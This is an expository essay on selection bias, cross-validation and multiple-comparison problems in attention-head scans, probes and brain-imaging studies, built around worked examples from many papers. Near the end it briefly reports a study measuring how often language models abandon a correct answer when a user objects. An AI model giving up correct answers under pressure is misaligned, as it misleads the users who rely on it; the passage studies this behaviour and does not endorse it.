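Circular selection is harder to spot when a study appears to test its predictions on separate data. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined two well-known data sets used to classify tissue samples by gene activity. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. The other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia.

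Several groups had reported that two or three genes could classify these samples with few or no errors. They often tested this with leave-one-out cross-validation, training a classifier on all but one sample, predicting the label of the one left out, and repeating this for every sample. But they had already used all the samples to choose the genes, so each sample had helped choose the genes that later predicted its label.

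Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the analysis but selected the genes inside the cross-validation, with a separate selection for each training set. The table below compares the error rates.

| Data | Genes chosen once, on all samples | Genes chosen again in each training set |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |

The figures in the middle column are for three genes. Those in the right column are roughly constant once the classifier uses a handful of genes or more.

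Splitting the data after choosing the genes does not solve the problem. In one earlier study that Ambroise and McLachlan discuss, the researchers chose three genes using every sample, then randomly split the samples into training and test sets 200 times. The average test error was 10.7% for the colon data and 0% for leukaemia, still below the corrected estimates. A researcher who picks L14H9 from 40 answers and then makes 200 random splits of those answers would make the same mistake.

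The bias also depends on how difficult the samples are to classify. Some of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and when Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, the estimated bias for one classifier almost vanished. They note that any choice of genes will do well once the difficult samples are gone. A low estimate of bias on clean data therefore may not apply to messier data.

*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification of cancer datasets* distinguishes this severe bias from a milder one, in which researchers use only the training data to produce candidate gene sets but choose the best one by its score on the validation data. A scan would have the milder bias if researchers ranked the heads on one half of the answers, tested the top ten on the other half, and reported the best score.

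### Three ways to divide 40 answers

The simplest safe design is to split the data once. With 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, a researcher could scan the heads on ten of each, write down the chosen head, statistic and direction, and test that choice once on the other 20 answers.

This is easy to explain, and it tests only one named head. But each half has only 20 answers. In a scan of 5,120 independent statistics, a head with a true d of 1 would rank first about 17% of the time with all 40 answers, but only about 3% of the time with 20. Even if the researcher found the right head, the test would be imprecise. For a head with no signal, the AUROC on 20 answers would fall between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of tests.

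Five-fold cross-validation uses the answers more efficiently. The researcher divides them into five groups of eight, called folds, with four correct and four wrong answers in each. They scan the heads on four folds, test the best-scoring head on the fifth, and repeat this until every fold has been the test fold. Each scan uses 32 answers, and each of the 40 answers is used for testing once.

The five scans may choose five different heads. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes, the sets chosen in different rounds usually share only a few genes. Cross-validation therefore estimates how well the whole procedure of scanning and choosing works, but it cannot confirm a particular head. The five results are also not independent, because any two training sets share 24 of their 32 answers. Treating the results as five separate experiments would make the estimate look too precise.

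A researcher might try several versions of the detector, such as entropy versus algebraic connectivity or one head versus ten, and report the best cross-validated AUROC. That figure is inflated even if the researcher selected the heads for each version using only the training folds. Choosing between versions therefore needs another layer of cross-validation.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect with random numbers. Each data set had 40 samples, 20 in each class, and 6,000 features unrelated to the classes, much like the simulated scan above. They tried different values of a setting that controls how many features the classifier uses, and kept the value with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8%, although the true error was 50%. In 18.5% of the data sets it was below 30%, which a researcher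 could easily mistake for a real signal.

They also give a simple formula for how often this happens. Suppose that K settings all have the same true error, and that each estimate is independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The probability that the lowest estimate is below the true error is then

1 − (1/2)^K

For ten settings, this is 99.9%.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias by putting the comparison of versions inside the training data as well. With 40 answers, it could work like this:

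1. Set aside one fold of eight answers, leaving 32.
2. Divide the 32 into four inner folds of eight. For each inner fold, scan the heads on the other 24 answers and score every version of the detector on the eight.
3. Choose the version with the best average score, and run its scan again on all 32 answers.
4. Test the resulting detector on the eight answers from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other four folds, and average the five results.

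To get a detector for later use, the researcher runs the same selection procedure on all 40 answers. The average from step 5 estimates how well that detector will work.

The table below compares the three designs for 40 answers. The last column gives the approximate chance that a head with a true d of 1 ranks first among 5,120 independent statistics in a single scan.

| Design | Answers in each scan | Answers per test | Scans | Real head ranks first |
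|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 32 | 8 | 5 | 10% |
| Nested cross-validation, inner scans | 24 | 8 | 20 | 4% |
| Nested cross-validation, outer scans | 32 | 8 | 5 | 10% |

The 25 scans of the nested design take little extra computing because the model has to process each answer only once. The main drawback is that the inner scans have just 12 answers per group, so they may select a poor version of the detector. Nested cross-validation gives a sound estimate of how well the procedure works, but the procedure may not work well with 40 answers.

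When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation on their random data, the average error was 54.2%, which is slightly too high. Leaving out one sample at a time is a more likely cause than the one they give, training on 39 samples instead of 40, because the true error on random data is 50% for any sample size. Each time a sample is left out, the training set has 19 samples from its class and 20 from the other, which can tilt a classifier towards the wrong class. Putting equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in each fold avoids this imbalance.

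Nested cross-validation also accounts only for the versions that the researcher includes in it. Someone who sees a disappointing result, thinks of a new statistic and runs everything again has used the test folds to make a choice. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes, such as whether a teenager had been suspended from school, using nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds. They did all of this on half of their 4,242 families and plan to run the final procedure once on the other half. A researcher with 40 answers has too few to set half aside, but can usually label more.

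### How large the bias is in practice

Two studies from 2026 give very different estimates of how much selection inflates results in trained neural networks. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied six models that process EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They trained a linear probe on each of several layers to see how well it could predict a label, such as whether a person had Alzheimer's disease. They then compared two ways of choosing which layer to report:

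penalty = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer that did best on validation data)

The average penalty across 36 combinations of model, data set and starting weights was 0.034, and the largest was 0.191. In nine of the 36, a middle layer looked better than the final one when chosen on test data but worse when chosen on validation data. For the model LuMamba, the middle layer's apparent advantage of 0.006 became a disadvantage of 0.139.

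The penalty averaged about 0.075 on the smallest test set, which had 159 short recordings, but only 0.016 and 0.011 on the others, which had 1,152 and 2,600. The 159 recordings also came from only four people, so they contain less information than 159 independent recordings would.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to 817 questions, after reducing each model's internal activity to a small number of dimensions. For Qwen2-7B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.910 and nested cross-validation gave 0.905. For GPT-2 Large, the ordinary estimate was 0.026 lower than the nested one. They concluded that choosing their method's settings did not inflate their results.

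Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Cho and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions at eight in the ordinary cross-validation, so they did not choose the best result on test data. The negative figure for GPT-2 Large probably means only that eight dimensions suited that model less well than the number the nested procedure chose. They also report results from the best layer of each model, but the number of dimensions is the only setting they list as searched in this check, so their comparison can't measure the bias from choosing a layer.

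The penalty that Jeon and colleagues measured has the opposite weakness. It can never be negative, because no layer can beat the best test score. Part of it may come from luck in the best test score, and part from the validation data picking a layer that really is worse. The second part doesn't inflate anyone's reported result, so 0.034 probably overstates the inflation.

The bias would probably have been smaller in the language models even with identical methods. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, warn that choosing between models with a noisy criterion can cause overfitting, even if the criterion is right on average. With two answers to each of 817 questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.91 is only about 0.007. Cho and colleagues also tried only ten numbers of dimensions, and neighbouring ones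 gave similar results. Picking the best of ten similar scores with so little noise could not have raised the AUROC by much.

A scan of attention heads on 40 answers has far more candidates and much noisier scores than either study. In the simulated scan of 5,120 independent statistics, choosing the best one on the test data raised its AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.82. That increase is nearly ten times the average penalty in the EEG models.

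## Spectral signatures of valid proofs

When a study has hundreds of labelled examples and a very large effect, selection inflation is not the main worry. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) found differences of up to d = 3.30 in how language models process valid and invalid mathematical proofs, far larger than chance alone could produce across a few hundred comparisons. But humans wrote the valid proofs, and language models wrote the invalid ones. A correction for multiple comparisons can show that the two groups differ, but not whether the difference comes from the logic or the author.

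### Five statistics per layer

Noël used 454 proofs of competition problems written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step. Of these, 154 were valid proofs by humans, and 300 were proofs that language models had written and Lean had rejected. Noël ran each proof through seven language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

For each layer, Noël averages the attention of all the heads and treats the tokens as points in a network. The strength of the link between tokens i and j, wᵢⱼ, is the average of the attention weights in the two directions. Each token also has a list of numbers, xᵢ, that represents it at that layer. The energy of the layer adds up how much linked tokens differ:

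energy = Σ wᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The sum covers every pair of tokens, and it is low when strongly linked tokens have similar numbers. Noël computes four other statistics:

- Smoothness is one minus the energy divided by its largest possible value.
- Algebraic connectivity is low when the network nearly splits into separate groups.
- The high-frequency ratio is the share of the layer's activity that changes abruptly between linked tokens.
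- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread between gradual and abrupt patterns.

Averaging across heads and computing five statistics per layer gives 160 comparisons for a model with 32 layers, compared with 5,120 for the same statistics on each of 1,024 heads. However, the averaged scan can't be used to identify a particular head.

### A scan that passes its correction

The table below gives the largest effect that Noël highlights for each model.

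| Model | Statistic | Layer | Size of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness | 25 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Algebraic connectivity | 0 | 3.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High-frequency ratio | 30 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | High-frequency ratio | 11 | 2.97 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy | 0 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | High-frequency ratio | 26 | 2.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness | 26 | 2.09 |

Chance can't explain these results. With 454 proofs, the largest d among 160 independent statistics with no signal would typically be only about 0.26. For Llama-3.1-8B, 156 of the 160 comparisons passed Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05. With so many findings, that procedure hardly corrects anything, because its cut-off rises to 156/160 × 0.05, or 0.049, which a d of about 0.19 is enough to pass. But the strongest results had p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ and would pass any standard correction.

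It is less clear what the statistics measure. By Noël's definition, smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, but some group averages in the appendix fall outside that range, including −0.144 for invalid proofs in Phi-3.5-mini and 1.012 in Llama-3.2-3B. Numerical error or a different formula in the code could explain this. Either would make the study's largest effect, a difference in smoothness in Phi-3.5-mini, harder to interpret.

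Noël also describes a consistent signature, in which valid proofs have higher smoothness and spectral entropy. The appendix shows a more mixed pattern. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have much lower spectral entropy at layer 25 (d = −2.84) but much higher at layer 27 (d = 2.56). One might expect this if the two groups of texts differ in many ways at once, so that almost any statistic separates them in one direction or the other.

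Noël estimated the accuracy of the detector in three ways:

| Method | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Best settings, chosen and scored on all the proofs | 85.9–95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation | 82.8–85.9% |
| Single held-out test | 73.6–83.5% |

The held-out test used a fifth of the data, about 91 proofs, so its results have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The nested results are more precise but still about ten points below the first row for most models. Noël attributes the gap to the need to calibrate a threshold and argues that a detector with a single threshold can't overfit much. But choosing the statistic and layer gives it more ways to overfit. The labels are a better explanation for the gap than the threshold, which doesn't seem to matter much, since moving it by 10% changed the accuracy by less than 2.5 points.

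### Human and model authors

In the original data, each proof's label corresponds exactly to whether a human or a model wrote it, so a statistic that detects only authorship would separate the two groups completely.

To check for this, Noël compared 16 model-written proofs that were correct but rejected by Lean for technical reasons with 16 that contained real errors. The table below gives d for this comparison and for the full one, and includes three simpler attention statistics. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the attention weights are.

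| Statistic | Full comparison | Model-written proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 1.36 | −0.09 |
| Gini coefficient | 1.53 | 0.16 |
| Largest attention weight | 1.76 | −0.12 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 3.02 | 1.30 |

The simpler statistics all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁴ in the full comparison, so they would have survived a Bonferroni correction for billions of tests. Their effects almost vanished when a model had written all the proofs. With 16 proofs per group, chance could move d by about 0.7 in either direction, too little to hide effects of 1.4 to 1.8. Noël concludes that these statistics had been detecting who wrote the proofs.

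Algebraic connectivity at the final layer still had an effect size of d = 1.30 (p = 0.002), while the other spectral statistics were not significant. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 25 tests, which is enough for five statistics at one layer but not for a scan of every layer. Noël calls this result suggestive but not definitive.

Noël also interprets the fall from 3.02 to 1.30 as a sign that about half of the signal came from authorship and the rest from logic. That split is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for 1.30 runs from about 0.5 to 2.1. The two figures also come from different layers, with 3.02 coming from layer 0 of Llama-3.2-1B.

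As a second control, Noël corrupted the logic of valid human-written proofs, making 40 altered versions by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas. In the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the average high-frequency ratio rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (d = 1.10). Changes were also significant for seven other combinations of statistic and layer.

This is better evidence that the statistics respond to something other than authorship. But the rise of 0.047 is about 40% of the gap in the main comparison, where the averages were 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones. The rest could come from authorship, or from models making worse errors than the ones Noël introduced. A missing step or an out-of-place lemma also makes a text less predictable, and attention might respond to that rather than to the broken logic. A researcher could test this with edits that make the text equally unpredictable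 but leave the proofs valid.

The groups may also differ in length. Noël sorted the proofs into five bins by length and found an accuracy of 87% to 100% in each, so the detector does not simply measure length.

### Labels that changed after the detector disagreed

Lean can reject a correct proof because it runs out of time or can't find a library. In one of Noël's examples, the proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11 was a single arithmetic command. It was correct, but Lean timed out.

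Noël noticed such cases when looking at proofs that the detector had classified as valid but Lean had rejected. Many seemed correct, so Noël relabeled them as valid. The main results, including d values up to 3.30, use these revised labels.

Many of the label changes may be right, but the procedure favours the detector because each change turns one of its errors into a success, whether or not the new label is correct. Relabelling 51 of the 454 proofs this way adds 11 percentage points to the detector's accuracy.

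The table below shows how much this could matter, starting from the accuracy of Noël's best two-statistic rule for each model. The fourth column recalculates that accuracy with the original labels, assuming the rule classified every relabelled proof as valid. The last column gives the accuracy of an imaginary detector that classifies each proof only by who wrote it.

| Model | Labels changed | Accuracy, revised labels | Accuracy, original labels | Author detector, revised labels |
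|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 | 95.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41 | 94.9% | 85.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 94.1% | 85.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40 | 94.5% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 89.9% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 51 | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 86.1% | 78.2% | 92.1% |

For six of the seven models, the recalculated accuracy is between 82.6% and 85.9%, almost exactly the range that Noël reports for nested cross-validation. Noël does not state which labels the nested and held-out results use. If they use the original labels, most of the ten-point gap comes from the relabelling, and neither calibration nor overfitting is needed to explain it. The weakest held-out result, 73.6%, would also be less than eight points better than always answering "invalid", which is right 66% of the time with the original labels and about 57%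 with the revised ones.

The author detector does better than the real one for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and is within seven points of it for the other models. High accuracy on the revised labels is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to logic.

The number of changes also differs between models, although the proofs are the same. After the revision, the data set has 205 valid proofs when the detector uses Llama-3.2-1B and 187 when it uses Qwen2.5-7B. If all 51 changes for Llama-3.2-1B are right, at least 18 valid proofs still count as invalid for Qwen2.5-7B, and the detector's rejections of them are scored as correct.

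Noël examined the disagreements for all seven models and reports that the proofs several models had flagged were overwhelmingly correct. This supports the new labels, but to evaluate the detector we would also need to know how many of the other rejected proofs were correct. If Lean had rejected most of the 300 for technical reasons, a detector that picked 51 of them at random would have done just as well. A fairer check would be to have mathematicians judge all 300 without seeing the detector's output.

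The relabelling may also have affected the control with 16 correct model-written proofs. Noël calls both these proofs and the relabelled ones "reclaimed". If the 16 came from the relabelled group, their selection depended partly on the detector, and they would differ from other proofs on its statistics even if those statistics had nothing to do with logic.

To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose that the detector's scores for the 300 rejected proofs are normally distributed noise. The detector classifies the top 51 as valid, and a researcher compares 16 of those with 16 of the rest. The difference between the groups would be about d = 2.8 on the detector's score. It would still be about d = 1.3, the same as Noël's result, on another statistic that has a correlation of 0.63 with that score. The simpler attention statistics would show no difference if they were unrelated to the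 score.

### Informal mathematics

Noël also tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 solutions to mathematics problems in ordinary language, 53 of them valid. The largest d fell from 3.02 to 0.78, and the best statistic was now algebraic connectivity at layer 14 instead of layer 0.

This result is probably not due to chance. The model has 16 layers, so the scan covers 80 comparisons, and the best of 80 independent statistics with no signal would typically have a d of about 0.39. The p-value of 0.0002 also passes a Bonferroni correction for 80 tests. But 0.78 is the largest of many estimates, so it is probably somewhat too high.

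The effect is of little use for detection. The detector classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, one solution more than always answering "invalid" would have (76.6%). On a set of 98 solutions, half of them valid, its accuracy was 68.4%.

Noël suggests that errors in formal proofs show up as abrupt local changes, while errors in ordinary language disconnect parts of the argument. That would explain why the best statistic changed, but Noël proposed it after seeing the result. Alternatively, the formal proofs may have been easier to separate because humans wrote one group and models wrote the other. Testing the best statistic and layer from the formal proofs on the ordinary-language arguments, without a new search, would have shown more directly whether the same signal carries over.

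### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Some of the strongest effects in Noël's scan come from layer 0, the first layer. At that point the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, so its attention depends only on the individual tokens and their positions. It is hard to see how these effects could reflect whether an argument is valid, but differences in vocabulary or formatting could easily produce them.

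A random-network null can test whether a result depends on what the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the procedure:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the result.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, keeping the same architecture.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the same examples, including the training of any classifier.
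4. Do steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a random network does at least as well as the trained one.

The p-value formula is the same as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper applied this test to BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, it averaged the model's activity over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. The probes did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, with large effect sizes. The later layers showed an upward trend, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 versions of BERT with random weights.

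This happens because a random network still produces different activity for different words. If positive reviews contain "excellent" more often, a probe can learn to recognise the activity that this word produces. Neither a Bonferroni correction nor held-out data would reveal the problem, because the probe does predict sentiment on new sentences. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to compute sentiment at that layer.

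Other results in the paper partly survived the test. When probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. The third experiment used the small language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings and were clearly better than the random layers by the end of the model.

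What the test can show depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising everything tests whether training matters at all, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. The researcher can also randomise a single block of layers or use a copy of the model from partway through training. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, since much of it is already available from the tokens, as the paper points out for parts of speech.

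For Noël's scan, a researcher could randomise the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, compute all 80 statistics on the same proofs, and keep the largest d from each random network. This would also correct for searching across the 80 statistics, and 19 random networks would be enough for a p-value of 0.05. If the random networks often produced a d near 3, the difference would have to come from the texts and the architecture. If they did not, training would matter, but the trained model might still be distinguishing the proofs by author rather than by logic.

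### When 94 of 96 heads are significant

A scan that tries to single out one head also has a problem when nearly every result is significant. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how Qwen3.6-27B uses a fact that the prompt implies but does not state. Only one in four of the model's layers has ordinary attention.

Each prompt contained a table that matched languages to symbols, followed by a passage in one of those languages. In one version, the task was to give the symbol for the passage's language, which required identifying the language first. In the control version, the task was to say whether the passage contained a question mark. For 200 passages, Mazaheri measured how much more each head attended to the passage in the first version than in the control.

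The comparison covered 96 heads in four layers, and 94 of them passed Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05. Mazaheri calls the correction uninformative here. It tests whether each head's attention changes at all, and the two questions differ enough to change attention in almost every head. With 200 pairs of prompts, an average change of only 0.2 standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.005.

To show that one head is special, a researcher has to compare it with the other heads. Earlier experiments had singled out L39H15, whose attention to the passage rose by 0.155 (95% confidence interval 0.149 to 0.160). That increase was only at the 92nd percentile of the 72 heads in the other three layers, so about six of those heads changed more.

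The case for layer 39 as a whole depends on which heads are compared. Its most responsive head changed 4.5 times as much as the median head in the other layers, but this compares a maximum with a median. When Mazaheri shuffled the heads between layers, a randomly chosen layer scored 3.46 on the same measure. Comparing the medians gives a ratio of 1.90, and comparing the maximums gives 1.16.

Mazaheri does not attach a p-value to any of these ratios, because the sample size for a claim about a layer is the number of layers, and there were only four. Even if layer 39 came first on a measure chosen in advance, it would have a one in four probability of doing so by chance. Measuring more passages would make each head's estimate more precise but would not change that probability.

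Individual heads were also unstable in another of Mazaheri's experiments, which used activation patching on a task about tracking objects as they swap places. Each test took its replacement activity from a randomly assigned second prompt. Mazaheri ran the experiment with four random assignments, each time testing the same number of components, 42, including whole layers and single heads. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant, but only 14 were significant all four times. Ten of the 12 components that Mazaheri lists as unstable were individual heads in layer 39. A researcher who used only one assignment could not have told which of the significant heads would be significant again.

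## Small-sample findings that were tested again

The most direct way to check a scan's top result is to test it again on new data. Brain imaging has a good record of such tests because several projects have each imaged thousands of people, which lets researchers check what small studies would have found.

### Brain scans of 50,000 people

In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) examined studies that look for links between differences in people's brains and differences in traits such as cognitive ability or mental health. Most such studies are small. In September 2021, the median study on OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain scans, had 23 people. Marek and colleagues used three data sets with about 50,000 people in total.

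One study of 3,928 children computed about 11 million correlations between brain measures and traits. In absolute value, the median correlation was 0.01, and only 1% were above 0.06. The largest that held up in separate data was 0.16, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.32 between two groups of equal size.

In a study of 25 people, a correlation must be at least 0.40 to have a p-value below 0.05, which is two and a half times the largest correlation that replicated. When Marek and colleagues drew random samples of 25 children, 99% of the estimates were within 0.52 of the full-sample value. Two samples could therefore easily show correlations of opposite sign for the same brain measure.

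Larger samples helped, but slowly. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their full-sample value. Marek and colleagues also checked how often a significant correlation was significant again, with the same sign, in a second sample of the same size. It was about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people and 25% of the time with 1,964. At that size, the top 1% of correlations were still inflated by 78% on average.

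Correcting for multiple comparisons made successful replication less likely because a result had to pass a stricter threshold in both samples. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power requires about 2,200 people without a correction and about 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction.

Even these replication rates may be too optimistic, because Marek and colleagues drew their smaller samples from the same large data set that they treated as the truth. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, tested this method on random data for 1,000 simulated people, with no real correlations. When the samples were as large as the full data set, they repeated its chance correlations, so the method estimated a power of 63% when only 5% of results should have been significant.

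Burns and colleagues conclude that these studies need tens of thousands of people, not thousands. They point out that Marek and colleagues estimated 68% power for the full set of 3,928 children, but only about 1% for samples of 4,000 from a much larger set of adults. The adults' shorter and less reliable scans could explain part of that gap. The criticism doesn't affect the finding that most true correlations are tiny, because that finding came from the full data sets.

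A researcher scanning attention heads could make the same mistake by resampling the 40 answers from a pilot to see whether the top head is stable. A head with no signal but an observed d of 1.30 would be significant at 0.05 in more than 95% of resamples, so the researcher would need new answers to show that the original result was luck.

### Designs that need fewer people

Marek and colleagues got better results with multivariate methods, which combine many brain measures into one prediction, much as a detector can average many heads. The best multivariate prediction had a correlation of 0.39 with the trait in new data, compared with 0.16 for the best single measure. But correlations were still inflated in the data used to build the models, where they averaged 0.46, compared with 0.17 in new data.

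Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 figure came from testing the models on their own training data. Without cross-validation, they got a correlation of about 0.5 even after shuffling the trait among people. With cross-validation, the first estimates were not inflated on average. Using a different prediction method on one of the three data sets, they also found that 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six traits they tested.

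Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) replied to Spisak and colleagues by running the same code on the larger and more diverse group of children. Of 64 combinations of brain measure and trait, 31% replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500 and none with 75. The strongest correlation, with cognitive ability, was about 40% lower than in the data Spisak and colleagues had used.

Both teams agree that detecting strong effects takes fewer people, but they disagree about how common strong effects are. The reply seems more relevant to someone planning a new study, because a researcher doesn't know beforehand whether an effect is strong. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues also cite a competition to detect autism from brain scans, in which cross-validated results improved the longer researchers worked with the data. The models with the best cross-validated results then did worse on unseen data.

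Studies can also use fewer people by comparing each person with themselves. Spisak and colleagues give the example of models that detect changes in a person's state, such as pain, instead of lasting differences between people. Models trained on as few as 20 people had an effect size of 2.3 in more than 600 others. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues found in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (2024) that scanning each person twice instead of once raised the standardised effect of age on brain volume by 156% in one data set, and that further scans added little.

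The equivalent for attention heads is to compare two answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong. This removes differences between questions, which may account for much of the variation in a head's entropy. If the two answers' entropies have a correlation of r, the effect size for the paired comparison is

d_paired = d / √(2(1 − r))

With r = 0.8, a d of 0.5 becomes 0.79. The researcher would then need about 15 pairs (30 answers) for 80% power, instead of 128 answers to unrelated questions. But pairs exist only for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so the result may not apply to questions it always gets wrong.

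### Five heads in GPT-2

In Huang's study of GPT-2 small, one claim about a set of heads held up in a second test and another did not. The model had to continue sequences in which four words appear and then the first three repeat, so the right next word was the fourth. Huang measured the log-probability of the right word with and without each head. A drop of 0.412 nats (natural-log units) means that the probability of the right word falls to about two-thirds of its former value.

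The five chosen heads had an average drop of 0.412 on the 100 examples Huang had held out. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from all 144. Their average drop was 0.029, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. None reached 0.412 (p = 0.001). Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, which might matter more for any task, so Huang also drew random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of those reached 0.412 either.

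The other claim was that these heads matter more for copying than for other tasks. Huang tested it by comparing the drop on copying with the drop on simple addition problems. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.273 on average, which was 0.139 less than the drop on copying. Among random sets of heads, 90% had a difference between −0.130 and 0.163, so the chosen heads were within the usual range (p = 0.078).

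In the larger run with 500 examples, the effect on copying was again larger than the effect of every random set, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

If we convert the 90% ranges into standard deviations, assuming a normal distribution, the effect on copying was more than eight standard deviations above the average random set, while the difference between tasks was only about 1.4 above. A result that close to those of the random sets can easily change when the examples change.

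Selection inflation was also small for the effect on copying, because the estimates had little noise. Huang ranked all 144 heads by their effect on each half of the examples, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. The examples all followed one template, which probably reduced the noise. A scan of entropy on 40 varied answers would be much noisier.

In the larger run, about 27% of random sets favoured copying at least as much as the chosen set did, which is what the second p-value of 0.274 means. If that figure is accurate, the chosen heads are not unusually specific to copying, and adding examples would not change that. Huang's test compares the chosen heads with other heads, so more examples make the estimate of each head's effect more precise but don't reduce the real differences between heads.

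The result may not hold for every model. Huang ran the same procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, and the difference between tasks was 0.492 (p = 0.001). The only comparison task was also limited, because it was addition and GPT-2 small got none of the problems right. So the comparison could detect heads whose removal disrupts the model in general, but it provides little evidence about heads that contribute to arithmetic.

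Repeating a test can't reveal a mistake that is present both times. Huang began with existing code that was supposed to switch off one head at a time, but it removed part of the attention layer's output after the model had mixed the heads together. The effects it measured were almost unrelated to those from the corrected code (a correlation of 0.057), and the two versions' top five heads didn't overlap. Running the faulty code on held-out examples could have given a stable ranking of the wrong quantities.

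### Results from locked test sets

Huang chose and tested the heads within one automated run. In two other studies from 2026, development took longer and the researchers could try many things, so they kept a locked test set and scored it only once.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied whether a language model's internal activity contains information about an option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze with two possible first moves and chose one. Sion recorded the model's activity just before it answered and trained a probe to identify, from six candidates, the position two steps along the path the model did not choose. The probe succeeded only if it was right for both mazes in a matched pair, which random guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time.

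During development, Sion tried 136 combinations of layer and probe settings. The best succeeded on 3.0% of pairs, while a simple baseline that used features of the prompt and the model's choice succeeded on 15.6%. Sion had fixed the analysis in advance and ran the locked test despite the poor result. On 293 new pairs, the probe succeeded on 2.0% and the baseline on 19.5%.

A negative result like this tends to hold up when tested again, because there is no inflated estimate to shrink. But the locked test confirmed only that this probe does not work. Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even positions that the prompt named directly, so its failure was no evidence about whether the model represents the rejected path.

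An improved probe did much better on the development data, with a success rate of 69%, but only two positions were possible at that depth, one on each path. A method that identified the position on the chosen path and then picked the other one succeeded on 82% of pairs. The improved probe might therefore have had no information about the rejected path.

Sion redesigned the mazes to prevent this shortcut and first checked that the probe could read simpler information, which it did with 89% accuracy. The probe was then right about the rejected path 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion decided not to run another locked test because even 600 new groups of mazes would have given only about 35% power to detect an advantage of two percentage points.

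In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They compared each model's predictions with its measured behaviour across many situations. After working with the development data, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits, then scored the test data once. Nine outcomes held, one held partly and three failed.

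The table below compares some of the results. The first row gives a correlation between predicted and measured behaviour, and the others give differences between two such correlations.

| Result | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions by models that saw the exact test questions | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Advantage in predicting own behaviour over other models', on misuse under pressure | 0.21 | −0.11 |
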